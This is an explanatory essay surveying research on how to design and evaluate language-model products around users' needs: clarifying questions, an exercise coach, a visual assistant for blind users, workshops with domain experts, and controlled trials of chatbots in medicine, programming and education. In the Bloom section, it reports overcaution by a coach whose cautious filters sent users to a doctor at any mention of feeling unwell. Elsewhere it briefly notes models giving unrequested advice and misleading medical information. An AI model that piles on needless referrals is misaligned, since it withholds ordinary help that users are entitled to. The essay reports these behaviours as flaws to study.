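One remedy is to give people something that works and watch what they ask of it. This used to be difficult. Yang and colleagues started from the problem that the usual methods of sketching and prototyping were hard to adapt to AI. Language models have made it much easier, and a designer can now write a page of instructions in the morning and have a nurse try the result in the afternoon. Yang told AI2050 that companies used to be held back mainly by a lack of data and machine-learning engineers, and can now achieve much more without them.

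But a working prototype is not enough. The ten people in the GPT-3 study had one, along with a tool for testing it, and still struggled. *Participatory prompting* (2023) proposes adding a researcher, who studies how the participant works and then helps them use a real model on that work, so the participant doesn't have to develop a prompting strategy. For example, a nurse could say "no, shorter, and put the allergies first", and the researcher would turn that into a prompt.

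The paper describes a study still in preparation, so it has no results yet. A drawback of the method is that the nurse sees an expert using the model, so she may discover a real need that she couldn't meet by herself on a night shift.

### Models that ask

A model can do some of the researcher's work by asking users questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model receives a description of the subject, asks the user a question and uses the reply to choose the next question. After five minutes, a model reads the exchange and predicts what that user would decide in new cases. The researchers then compare the predictions with the user's own decisions.

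A test of GATE with 388 people used GPT-4 both to ask questions and to predict people's preferences. The topics were which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a web form should accept. Some participants answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences.

GATE's predictions were better than those based on the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. The questions didn't seem to change people's minds, since both groups made similar decisions afterwards.

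For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information about the person. That may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The written rule was clear but didn't match what the participant wanted, and this became apparent only when they judged a concrete example.

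GATE predicts yes-or-no decisions, which is easier than writing a toast that somebody will like. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses longer tasks by changing how a model is trained. Ordinary post-training rewards one reply at a time, and a full answer usually looks more helpful than a question. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The model without the new training immediately wrote one that also deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The model with it first asked about the user's preferences, then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge that scored only the first replies rated the faulty program as more helpful.

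Wu and colleagues therefore scored each reply by what it led to. The model proposed a reply to a conversation in progress. Another language model, simulating a user whose goal was hidden from the first model, then continued the conversation for a turn or two. The score rose if the result met the goal and the conversation was engaging, and fell if the user had a lot to read and write. Training then made high-scoring replies more likely.

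To test the result, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. All three used the same small model, Llama 3.1. One was unchanged, one was told to ask questions, and one had the new training. Compared with the unchanged model, the trained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Telling the model to ask questions worked less well. By the study's figures, people who used that assistant took about 6% longer than those who used the unchanged model, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

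Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that tends to discuss things. Someone who only wanted a quick draft might have preferred the unchanged model.

### When is a question worth asking?

A model that always asked would be tiresome. Suppose the daughter's "Can you explain this?" probably means that she wants to know which tablets have changed, but might mean that she wants to know what should worry her. Let an answer to the right question be worth 1 and an answer to the wrong one 0.2, since she would still learn something from it. A clarifying question costs 0.1 in time and patience. If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, the two choices are worth:

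guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

asking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

At 60% confidence, guessing is worth 0.68 and asking is worth 0.9, so the model should ask. The two are equal when 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.9, which gives p = 87.5%. Above that confidence, the model should answer without asking.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes and on the user's patience.

| Situation | Wrong guess is worth | Question costs | Ask if confidence is below |
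|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87.5% |
| A wrong guess does harm | −1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| The user is in a hurry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 62.5% |

The calculation assumes that the daughter's reply always leads to the right answer, but she, like the participant with the email addresses, may not know what she wants. If her reply leads to the right answer only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.74. That is still better than guessing at 60% confidence, but the threshold falls to 67.5%.

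The model must also notice when a request is unclear. Wu and colleagues tested this on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, unchanged | 16% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1, trained to collaborate | 53% | 72% |

GPT-4o was much stronger than the small Llama but no more likely to ask clarifying questions, which suggests that greater ability alone doesn't make a model check what people mean. The trained model asked far more often when a question was needed, but it also asked when none was.

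Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often people's questions are ambiguous. If an ambiguous question has two equally likely meanings, then with the values from the first example, guessing is worth 0.6. Failing to ask therefore loses 0.3, while a needless question loses 0.1. The trained Llama then does better than the unchanged one if more than about 14% of questions are ambiguous. If each question lowers the value by 0.3 instead of 0.1, that threshold rises to about 60%. A company would therefore need to know how much its users mind being asked. A doctor between patients probably minds more than someone planning a holiday.

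### Inferring needs from activity

A model could avoid many questions if it knew something about the user. With permission, it might read the daughter's calendar and earlier chats, infer that she looks after her father and has an appointment with his doctor on Thursday, and explain the note with that visit in mind. If this raised its confidence from 60% to 90%, guessing would be worth 0.92, slightly more than asking.

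Ziems and colleagues point to several projects that build such pictures of users or give models more context about them, but report no results from these projects. In a study by Li and colleagues, some participants spent five minutes marking which of a series of news articles they would like to read, and a model inferred their tastes from those choices. It predicted their later decisions significantly worse than a model that had asked open-ended questions. But five minutes of choices is very little, and months of someone's activity might support much better guesses.

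Users' past activity, like a usage log, shows only what they have already tried. If a user has only ever asked about side effects, a model might infer that she cares about nothing else.

Overconfidence is especially harmful here. If the model estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time, it skips the question and gets 0.68 instead of the 0.9 it could have had. The daughter may not realise that the answer was a guess. A clarifying question at least shows her what information the model lacks.

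The calculation also leaves out privacy. Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can be enough to predict much else about them. The daughter's calendar and messages also contain information about her father, and he has not given permission.

### The case against the chat window

Many of these difficulties begin with the chatbot's empty text box. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the industry has settled on chatbots even though they often serve people badly. A search engine returns a list of sources, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, so the user may never learn what it left out. Chatbots also tend to end by offering a next step, which encourages people to continue when they might have done better to object. Users can ask for other views, but they have to think to ask and often need some skill at prompting.

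Ghosh and colleagues would put more effort into task-specific tools, with controls such as sliders, rule editors and simulations that let people change an input and watch the output change. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user has uploaded and cites them, and Anthropic's Claude Design, in which people edit a generated design directly. Such controls could help with the gulf of envisioning. Taylor's friend would see from a slider between "funny" and "moving" that there is a decision to make. Subramonyam and colleagues similarly suggest dedicated tools that request whatever a prompt lacks, such as the intended audience.

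Other complaints are about longer work. Participants in *Conversations in Space* (2026) said a single growing thread became hard to manage, and one participant sometimes filled a chat with so many unnecessary paths that starting again was easier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a model uses five tools at once, a single column of messages misrepresents what is happening. *Software as Content* (2026) calls the use of chat for such work "not a deliberate design decision but an inherited assumption".

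Despite these difficulties, people have taken up chatbots in enormous numbers. They need almost no training to start, and *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes chat as the natural place to ask, compare, plan and draft. Chat also suits unusual needs. A designer has to foresee a need before making a slider for it, and nobody is likely to have built a tool for a daughter who wants to discuss her father's tablets with his doctor on Thursday. This advantage matters a great deal for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses.

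Wide adoption shows that many people find chatbots useful, but it is weaker evidence that the chat window is a good interface. People may value the model and only tolerate the window, and most have never used an equally good model through a different interface. Ghosh and colleagues add that some people use chatbots because of pressure from employers and the market.

Their argument also goes beyond their evidence about the interface. They blame chatbots for lost jobs, deepfakes and the energy and water that data centres use, but they concede that task-specific tools built on the same computing, data and labour would cause the same harms.

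Their argument is more persuasive for tasks that many people repeat and whose main choices a designer can list. A tool for clinical notes, for example, should probably have a checkbox for leaving a remark out, so that the doctor doesn't have to think of asking. A text field beside it could handle whatever the designer didn't foresee, and Ghosh and colleagues accept natural language in that supporting role.

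Researchers still need to compare such designs using the same model. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* proposes a way to do this for interfaces that a model builds to suit each request. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also objects to a single authoritative voice and considers chatbots with several personas, but it warns that the alternatives may carry their own risks. Three differing explanations of the father's dizziness might stop his daughter from trusting a wrong one, or might leave her unsure which tablet to ask the doctor about.

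## What do interviews, diaries and design workshops add?

A designer who wants to replace the blank chat box with a tool for one kind of task has to know which choices the task involves. Few people can list these when asked, so researchers spend hours or weeks with a small group, asking about particular times they did the task and watching them work. Anthropic used its interviewer to conduct short interviews with about 80,000 people. A slower study may have only a dozen participants, but it can change a designer's idea of what the product is for.

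### A coach that holds back advice

Ziems and colleagues describe the obvious way to build an exercise coach on a language model. The developer collects data about each user, such as their step count and what stops them exercising, and has the model turn it into a plan. This assumes that good advice is the main thing people lack.

The Stanford study *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) began with hour-long interviews with 22 people. Twelve were health professionals, such as health coaches, personal trainers and physical therapists, and ten were people who might use a coach, from athletes to sedentary office workers. The professionals had different jobs and clients, but all of them described holding back from giving advice. One spoke of being "more in the passenger seat", and another said, "We're not advice givers". They explained that friends who ask for a workout plan never follow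 it, and that a doctor who tells a patient to go to a pool may not know whether the patient has access to one.

Later in the interviews, the researchers asked people to imagine an AI chatbot that helped them exercise. The expert who had said that coaches were not advice givers now suggested that an AI could help "come up with some solutions". If the researchers had asked only what an AI coach should do, they might have built a chatbot that mainly gave advice, which is not how the experts themselves coached.

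The interviews changed the problem from producing good advice to helping people work out what they wanted and what was stopping them. This was hard to get from GPT-4, the model they used, which tended to give advice nobody had asked for. So the researchers made it go through several steps before each reply:

1. A prompt checks whether the current topic, such as past injuries or goals, is finished. If so, the conversation moves to the next topic in an established Stanford coaching programme.
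2. The model picks one of 11 strategies from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing. It might ask a question, reflect back what the person said, or ask permission to make a suggestion.
3. The model writes a reply that follows the chosen strategy.
4. Another prompt checks whether the reply should include the person's health data, such as a chart of their steps.

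The measure of success changed too. Sixteen people each talked to GPTCoach in a one-hour session, and trained coders labelled what it said using a standard scheme for judging human counsellors. Over 93% of the labels were either neutral or consistent with motivational interviewing. However, about a third of all the labels were for giving information. This counts as neutral, but skilled counsellors do it less, so the 93% figure makes GPTCoach look better than it was.

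A comparison between GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 is more convincing. The researchers had both systems reply to the same 160 simulated conversations, and a coder labelled the replies without knowing which system wrote them. 43% of plain GPT-4's replies used persuasion without permission, compared with 8% of GPTCoach's.

The coders also noticed faults that did not show up in the percentages. When someone spoke in favour of changing, GPTCoach often responded with encouragement or advice, whereas a skilled counsellor would have explored the person's reasons further. It used too few reflections and talked more than the client. One coder compared it to a counsellor in training. The score counts kinds of remark, so an acceptable question counts in the system's favour even when it comes at the wrong moment.

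Participants felt well supported (4.8 out of 5), but several wanted firmer direction. One wished for a "taskmaster" when facing obstacles, then added that kindness would be better for someone who already felt they had not done enough. A single survey question about the ideal coach would have recorded only one of these wishes.

### Four weeks with the coach

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, a phone app with weekly plans, reminders and a coach that appears as a bee called Beebo. It also shows a garden that grows as the user completes activities. The researchers had asked 100 people to compare a garden with underwater and space scenes. The garden and space were about equally popular, but the researchers chose the garden because people who exercised little, and so most needed the app, rated it highest.

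Fifty-four people used the app for four weeks in May and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 26 of them to the full version and 28 to a version that had the plans, the garden and standard reminders but no language model.

| | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share getting 150 minutes of exercise a week, before the study | 31% | 41% |
| Same share during the study | 74% | 71% |
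| Rise in belief that their activity was good for them (5-point scale) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Rise in satisfaction with their activity (5-point scale) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fall in usability score (out of 100) | 11.6 | 4.7 |

Both groups became much more active. Average steps, distance, exercise time and energy use all rose slightly more in the group without the language model, but the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app. A developer could have judged the chatbot a success or dropped it, depending on whether they looked only at time in the app or only at step counts.

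The interviews help to explain these results. People in both groups mostly credited the plans, garden and reminders with getting them moving. Those with Beebo valued it for rearranging plans, for example by suggesting a walk round a shopping mall when it rained. They also said they thought about exercise differently. One realised that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise, and others became more forgiving of themselves on bad days.

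Ziems and colleagues conclude that the most important benefits came from the design process, not from a more capable model. Neither study tested that. No participants spent four weeks with a coach that gave orders, so we don't know whether holding back advice changed people's attitudes. The comparison group had no chatbot, so a simpler chatbot might have had some of the same effects. Some participants wanted more pressure, including one who complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that".

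### Diaries: blind users and a visual assistant

An interview depends on what people remember and can explain. Diary notes made soon after each event record occasions they would otherwise have forgotten. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a diary to study how blind people steer Be My AI, an app that describes a photograph and answers questions about it.

Eleven participants first came to a laboratory, where they practised ways of controlling the app's answers. For instance, they could ask for more or less detail, or say that they only wanted to find the soup. For the next ten days they used the app in their own lives, and each submitted at least 25 interactions. For each interaction, they noted their goal, how well they knew the place and whether they were short of time. The researchers then interviewed them about selected entries.

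Across 418 interactions, the app's answers were typically ten times as long as what the participants had typed or said. Conversations often had about three turns, but one had 21. Participants sometimes kept a conversation going out of curiosity. At other times they were clarifying an ambiguous answer or retaking a photograph because the object was out of view, and the app gave them little or no help with aiming the camera. In a usage log, any of these long conversations might look like keen interest.

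According to the notes and interviews, participants wanted short answers when they were in a hurry and fuller ones when they weren't. They also wanted directions from where they were standing rather than from the edge of the photograph, and a way to check answers when a mistake would be serious. Because the researchers had taught them to steer the app and asked them to experiment, we can't tell from the diaries how often blind people would try to steer it unprompted.

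### Observation: students and the labels on their talk

Observation can reveal things that people don't think to mention. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that labels what students say in maths lessons, for example as a question, a claim or off-task talk. The students never use the model, but they are indirect stakeholders because such labels could affect how teachers and researchers judge them.

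One researcher visited an American class of 13- and 14-year-olds seven times. On one visit, two students who were supposed to be talking worked in silence. They sat with a gap between their tables, which made it hard for them to hear each other. A transcript would have shown that they did not collaborate, but it would not have recorded the gap.

The researcher also interviewed four students and showed them the labels on their own conversations. The students agreed with most of the labels but objected to some for different reasons. The model had labelled Diego's "Sixty. Seventy." as a claim. He said he was only counting, and that a claim means saying "that's the answer". The labelling scheme already made this distinction, so the model had misapplied it, and better instructions might help. The model also labelled as a claim his remark that the answer felt like 28 "for some reason". He said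 this was a guess, and asked "There's no guess?" when he learned that the scheme had no such category, a gap that improving the model would not fix.

The third kind of objection is harder to settle. After struggling with a problem, Ximena said, "Math pisses me off", and the model labelled the remark off-task. She replied that she was "talking about math but not in a good way". Santos-Deonizio and colleagues argue that students should help decide what such labels mean. Ximena knows best what she meant, but a teacher might reasonably want to separate solving a problem from complaining about it, and whether to do so depends on what the measure is for. A label such as "frustrated with the task" could serve them both, and would be more useful to the teacher than "off-task".

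The usual test of the model would not have revealed any of this. Researchers had compared the model's labels with those of teachers and other educators, and it scored 0.95 for questions and 0.47 for disagreements, where 1 is perfect. Such a test measures how well a model reproduces adults' judgements, and the adults had no category for guesses either.

### Workshops: editors and journalists

Some professional standards are hard to state, even for the people who apply them every day. An editor may see at once that a paragraph is wrong for an encyclopedia without being able to name the rule it breaks. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues point out in *Editorial Alignment* (2026) that people asked about standards in the abstract tend to recite official policy or rationalise their own habits.

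Enni and colleagues held workshops with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia. In the first, the editors discussed how AI might change the way people get knowledge. Before the second, each editor worked alone on text that a language model had written, and they then compared their judgements as a group. The result was an "editorial standard", a document setting out the conditions that the encyclopedia's AI-written text should meet. The editors can revise it as the system and their own work change. Working alone first probably matters, because a group can easily settle on the opinion of whoever speaks first.

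Participants may also question who should own the system. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) explored what a journalist-led language model would look like. According to Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism*, they first consulted a product manager at a large news organisation, then interviewed around 20 people in small and large American newsrooms. Brown University Data Science Institute (2026) reports that they found a real appetite for an alternative to the big technology companies, along with important tensions. Ziems and colleagues describe one resulting requirement, an open model that newsrooms could train further for their own tasks.

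The project's main proposal was an organisation, the Newsroom Tooling Alliance. Fordham University's *Aimee Rinehart*, a profile of one of the researchers, describes the alliance as a framework for responsible AI development, and the project as based on newsroom-led governance and ethically obtained data. A usability test of a finished writing assistant is very unlikely to have produced this proposal, because participants would have been commenting on a product whose ownership was already settled. But we can't tell from the interviews whether newsrooms would pay for a model developed this way, or whether journalists would still prefer it if a commercial one worked better.

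### From findings to prompts, filters and data

Experts influenced GPTCoach through its prompts. For Bloom, the researchers also needed to stop the coach from doing harm, so they interviewed four more people, including a former health coach and someone who had trained coaches for clinical trials. They asked about real situations in which clients had been at risk and how a chatbot should respond. The answers shaped a list of five kinds of harm, such as encouraging overexertion, reinforcing an eating disorder, or endorsing exercise as a way to deal with guilt.

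The researchers turned each category into a filter, which is a prompt that makes a model judge whether a reply is harmful. If any filter flags a reply, another prompt rewrites it before the user sees it. The researchers also built a dataset of 600 example exchanges, half of them harmful. They used 100 as examples in the prompts and 400 to adjust the filters. Ten outside researchers wrote the other 100 as a final test.

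The filters caught at least 96% of the harmful replies in each set. After the replies were rewritten, the filters flagged at most about 1% of them. The second result is weaker evidence because the same filters did the checking, so a harm they could not recognise would have passed both times. The researchers also disagreed with the outsiders about whether seven of the outsiders' 100 examples were harmful, and decided that those seven were mislabelled. Correcting the labels raised the filters' accuracy from 85% to about 92%.

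The coach did not fully reflect what the experts meant. They had wanted it to send people to a professional when appropriate, but one user found that any mention of feeling unwell brought advice to "go see the doctor". An experienced human coach knows when that advice is unnecessary. The researchers made the filters cautious because they preferred false alarms to missed harms.

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues turned their diary study into a public dataset of photographs and conversations, with notes on the context. A developer could use it to test whether a new model gives a hurried person a short answer. The developer would need the notes because a photograph of a kitchen shelf alone doesn't show what a good answer would be.

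The right technical response may also be to leave a feature out. In *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 science journalists and showed them four hypothetical tools. The journalists saw AI that produces core ideas or drafts as a threat to their skills, autonomy and professional relationships. Many were wary even of a tool that adjusts a writer's voice, a task that sounds easy to automate, because they would lose an occasion to reflect. Because the tools were hypothetical, a developer could learn this before writing any code. But people may change their minds once they have a real tool and a deadline, so the finding is a better reason to leave drafting out of the first version than to rule it out for good.

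### When experts' time runs short

Experts rarely have as much time as a project needs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the three-person team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed it for 70.8 hours and interviewed developers and experts. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, whose main job was to help lecturers.

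The team wanted the consultants to supply example conversations for training, but had to find workarounds to collect them. When it still had too few, it used data augmentation, which artificially expands a small set of examples. The consultants and developers wrote the criteria for a good answer together. The team then divided the evaluation among the consultants, the developers and a language model that scored answers.

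The consultants trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. But they grew tired of repetitive tasks, and they struggled to design criteria because they knew little about how language models work. Some worried about putting their professional knowledge into training data, which raises the question of who owns it afterwards.

These compromises are sensible, but they make the results depend much more on a few hours of expert work. Suppose the consultants' examples all concern small seminars. Artificial examples based on them will probably concern small seminars too, and a model that scores answers against criteria from the same discussions may not mark down advice that would fail in a lecture hall with 300 students. More automatic scoring would make the team more confident without fixing this problem. It would be better to have the consultants review unfamiliar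 questions, along with any answers that the developers and the scoring model rate differently, and to leave routine cases to the model.

Szymanski and colleagues studied a single team, and the observer belonged to it. She could therefore follow informal decisions on the team's messaging channels, which an outside interviewer would have missed, but her presence may have influenced some of those decisions.

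### How much can a few people show?

If a share p of users have some need, and a researcher picks n users at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for groups the size of the maths students, the blind participants and GPTCoach's first interviewees.

| Share of users with the need | 4 people | 11 people | 22 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 91% | 99% |
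| 5% | 19% | 43% | 68% |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% |

A small study is therefore quite likely to find common needs but likely to miss rare ones. Its failure to find a problem is poor evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Even a difficulty that affects 24% of users would be absent from about one in 20 randomly chosen groups of 11 users.

Researchers seldom choose interviewees at random, often for good reasons. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) interviewed 16 people chosen for their different roles in different kinds of organisation. This improves the chance of hearing about an unusual need, but if ten of the 16 shared an opinion, it wouldn't follow that 63% of journalists did. Researchers would need a survey to estimate that percentage, and could use the interviews to decide what to ask.

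Other choices narrow the range of participants by accident. Bloom's participants had to own an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and they were richer and better educated than the general population. Only 342 of the 2,397 applicants were eligible. Jörke and colleagues acknowledge that people on low incomes often face greater barriers to exercise, so the study mostly missed a group that might need the coach more.

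Recruiting more people is not always a fair solution, because taking part is work. Each participant in the diary study spent about 15 hours on it and received $300. Researchers who study blind people also tend to recruit those they already know. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, for example, recruited partly from a list of their past participants. The same people may therefore do much of the work for everyone else, and become less typical as they gain experience. Ziems and colleagues add that trust takes a long time to build and that research should bring a community tangible benefits. A public dataset can help any developer, but the people who supplied the data get a better app only if a developer acts on it.

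### Do the findings apply to other products?

GPTCoach's central lesson does not apply to every chatbot. Someone who asks when a tax return is due wants the date, not a question about what the deadline means to them. The lesson may not even apply to every exercise app, since Jörke and colleagues leave open whether people who are already active would do better with a more prescriptive coach.

The reason GPTCoach needed so many prompts may apply to other systems. Jörke and colleagues suspect that models rush to give advice because post-training rewards single replies, the problem that Wu and colleagues tried to correct. If so, anyone building a counsellor or tutor on such a model would face the same difficulty. Jörke and colleagues' prompts helped only GPTCoach's users, and the next team would have to write its own unless the developer changed the model.

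A problem that appears in unrelated products is more likely to come from the underlying models. GPTCoach's messages were two to three times as long as its users', despite instructions to be brief, and Be My AI's answers were even longer relative to its users' messages. Developers have since replaced the models used in both products, and newer ones may be easier to keep brief. But making a model briefer for everyone would be risky. Bloom's designers kept long replies because the coach seemed less supportive when they tried shorter ones, while a blind person looking for a snack box in a hurry would have wanted short replies.

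## Can user experiments show whether a need has been met?

The Bloom study compared an exercise app that had a chatbot with a version that had no language model. People became much more active with either version, so much of the improvement probably came from the rest of the app or from taking part in a study. Without the comparison group, the chatbot would have looked very effective.

A controlled user study compares people who have a tool with similar people who don't. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more able to begin with. The comparison group may get another version of the product or carry on as usual, and any benefit is relative to what that group had. Researchers also have to measure something that matters to users, such as whether they passed an exam.

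A benchmark is a standard test of a model without its user. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot what is making her father dizzy. There is a 70% chance that she mentions the tablet responsible. If she does, there is a 95% chance that the model identifies it, and then a 60% chance that she picks that answer out from the other suggestions and acts on it. If every step has to go right, she succeeds 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 40% of the time. A model that always identified the tablet when she mentioned it would raise this only to 42%, but an interface that got her to list every tablet would raise it to 57%.

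Benchmarks can also mismeasure the model itself. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines tests in which a model decides how urgently a patient needs care. Requiring a letter from A to D instead of a free-text answer could by itself move the model's score on a single case between 0% and 100%.

### The public and medical decisions

In an Oxford-led trial published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also tested the models on the same ten scenarios without participants.

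| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than people using their usual sources. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information.

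The researchers also tried simulated patients. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither these nor high benchmark scores predicted how poorly people would do, so a developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have missed the problem. Simulated patients may be better than real people at passing on the relevant symptoms.

Bean and colleagues concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care, and calls performance in real situations the decisive test. The trial was only partly such a test, because its participants were not ill. Someone in real pain can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to describe the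 pain clearly.

The models are also old. GPT-4o seldom asked for clarification in Wu and colleagues' tests, and a newer model that asked more questions might get better information from people. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a higher benchmark score would be enough, but only repeating it would show how people do with the models of late 2026.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for the evaluation organisation METR, tested whether people who use a tool every day can judge whether it helps. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from their work, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of 246 tasks,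 the researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most of those who did used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 minutes |
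| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the programmers were clearly wrong to believe they had saved a fifth of their time. They had recorded their own hours, but nobody had done the same task with and without AI, so they had to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

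Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether the programmers were accepting slower work because it was easier, but if they were, the tool may still have given them something they wanted.

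The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 others, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

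People's refusal to work without a tool is strong evidence that they want it, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves, since the programmers in the first trial had also wanted AI. Self-reports have the same weakness. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group studied, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

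One solution is to give everyone AI, so that nobody has to work without it. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks. But the study covers only one task and can't show how either group would have done without AI.

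### Students in an exam without AI

Some trials have found clear benefits. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Some teachers built practice tutors that gave hints before answers, and others had students interview AI characters playing members of an organisation. The study covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

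The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. They measured how much each group's exam results had changed from earlier terms, then compared the two changes. For example, if scores rose by four points in classes with AI and by one point in classes still waiting, the estimated effect would be three points. Students took the exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, so a tool could not raise their scores by answering for them.

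Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 63rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers detected no change in engagement or in students' ratings of their courses. Yet when they asked students with AI about the tools themselves, 16 times as many said the tools had improved their experience as said they had worsened it. A university would have thought its students much more satisfied if it had relied on this survey, and would have missed the gain in learning if it had relied on course ratings.

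Li and colleagues attribute the result to the teachers' knowledge of their students, which would support human-centred design. But they compared the teachers' tools with a delayed start, not with a standard chatbot, so they can't show that the teachers' designs made the difference. The research team also gave the teachers technical support, which another university might not provide. The trial was too small to show which kinds of tool worked best.

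Ordinary chatbots can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students, chosen at random, use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

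Students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score in the second test by 25.5 points. Those who were allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured effect. Users sometimes judge a tool's effect accurately, but a developer cannot tell from their confidence alone whether they have done so.

### What short studies miss

How students used AI also seemed to matter. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of those who used it as working with AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and 9% as having it do the work for them. The second group's essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, their essays were slightly worse than the comparison group's. If the study had ended with the first essay, having AI do the work would have looked like the best way to use it.

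This comparison is fairly weak because students chose how to use AI, and the second group probably had fewer than ten people. Other experiments provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which some learners were randomly chosen to be steered towards using AI for explanation or practice, for example by withholding answers. The steering improved later test scores in four of the six. In another study they describe, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools did substantially worse on a later test without it.

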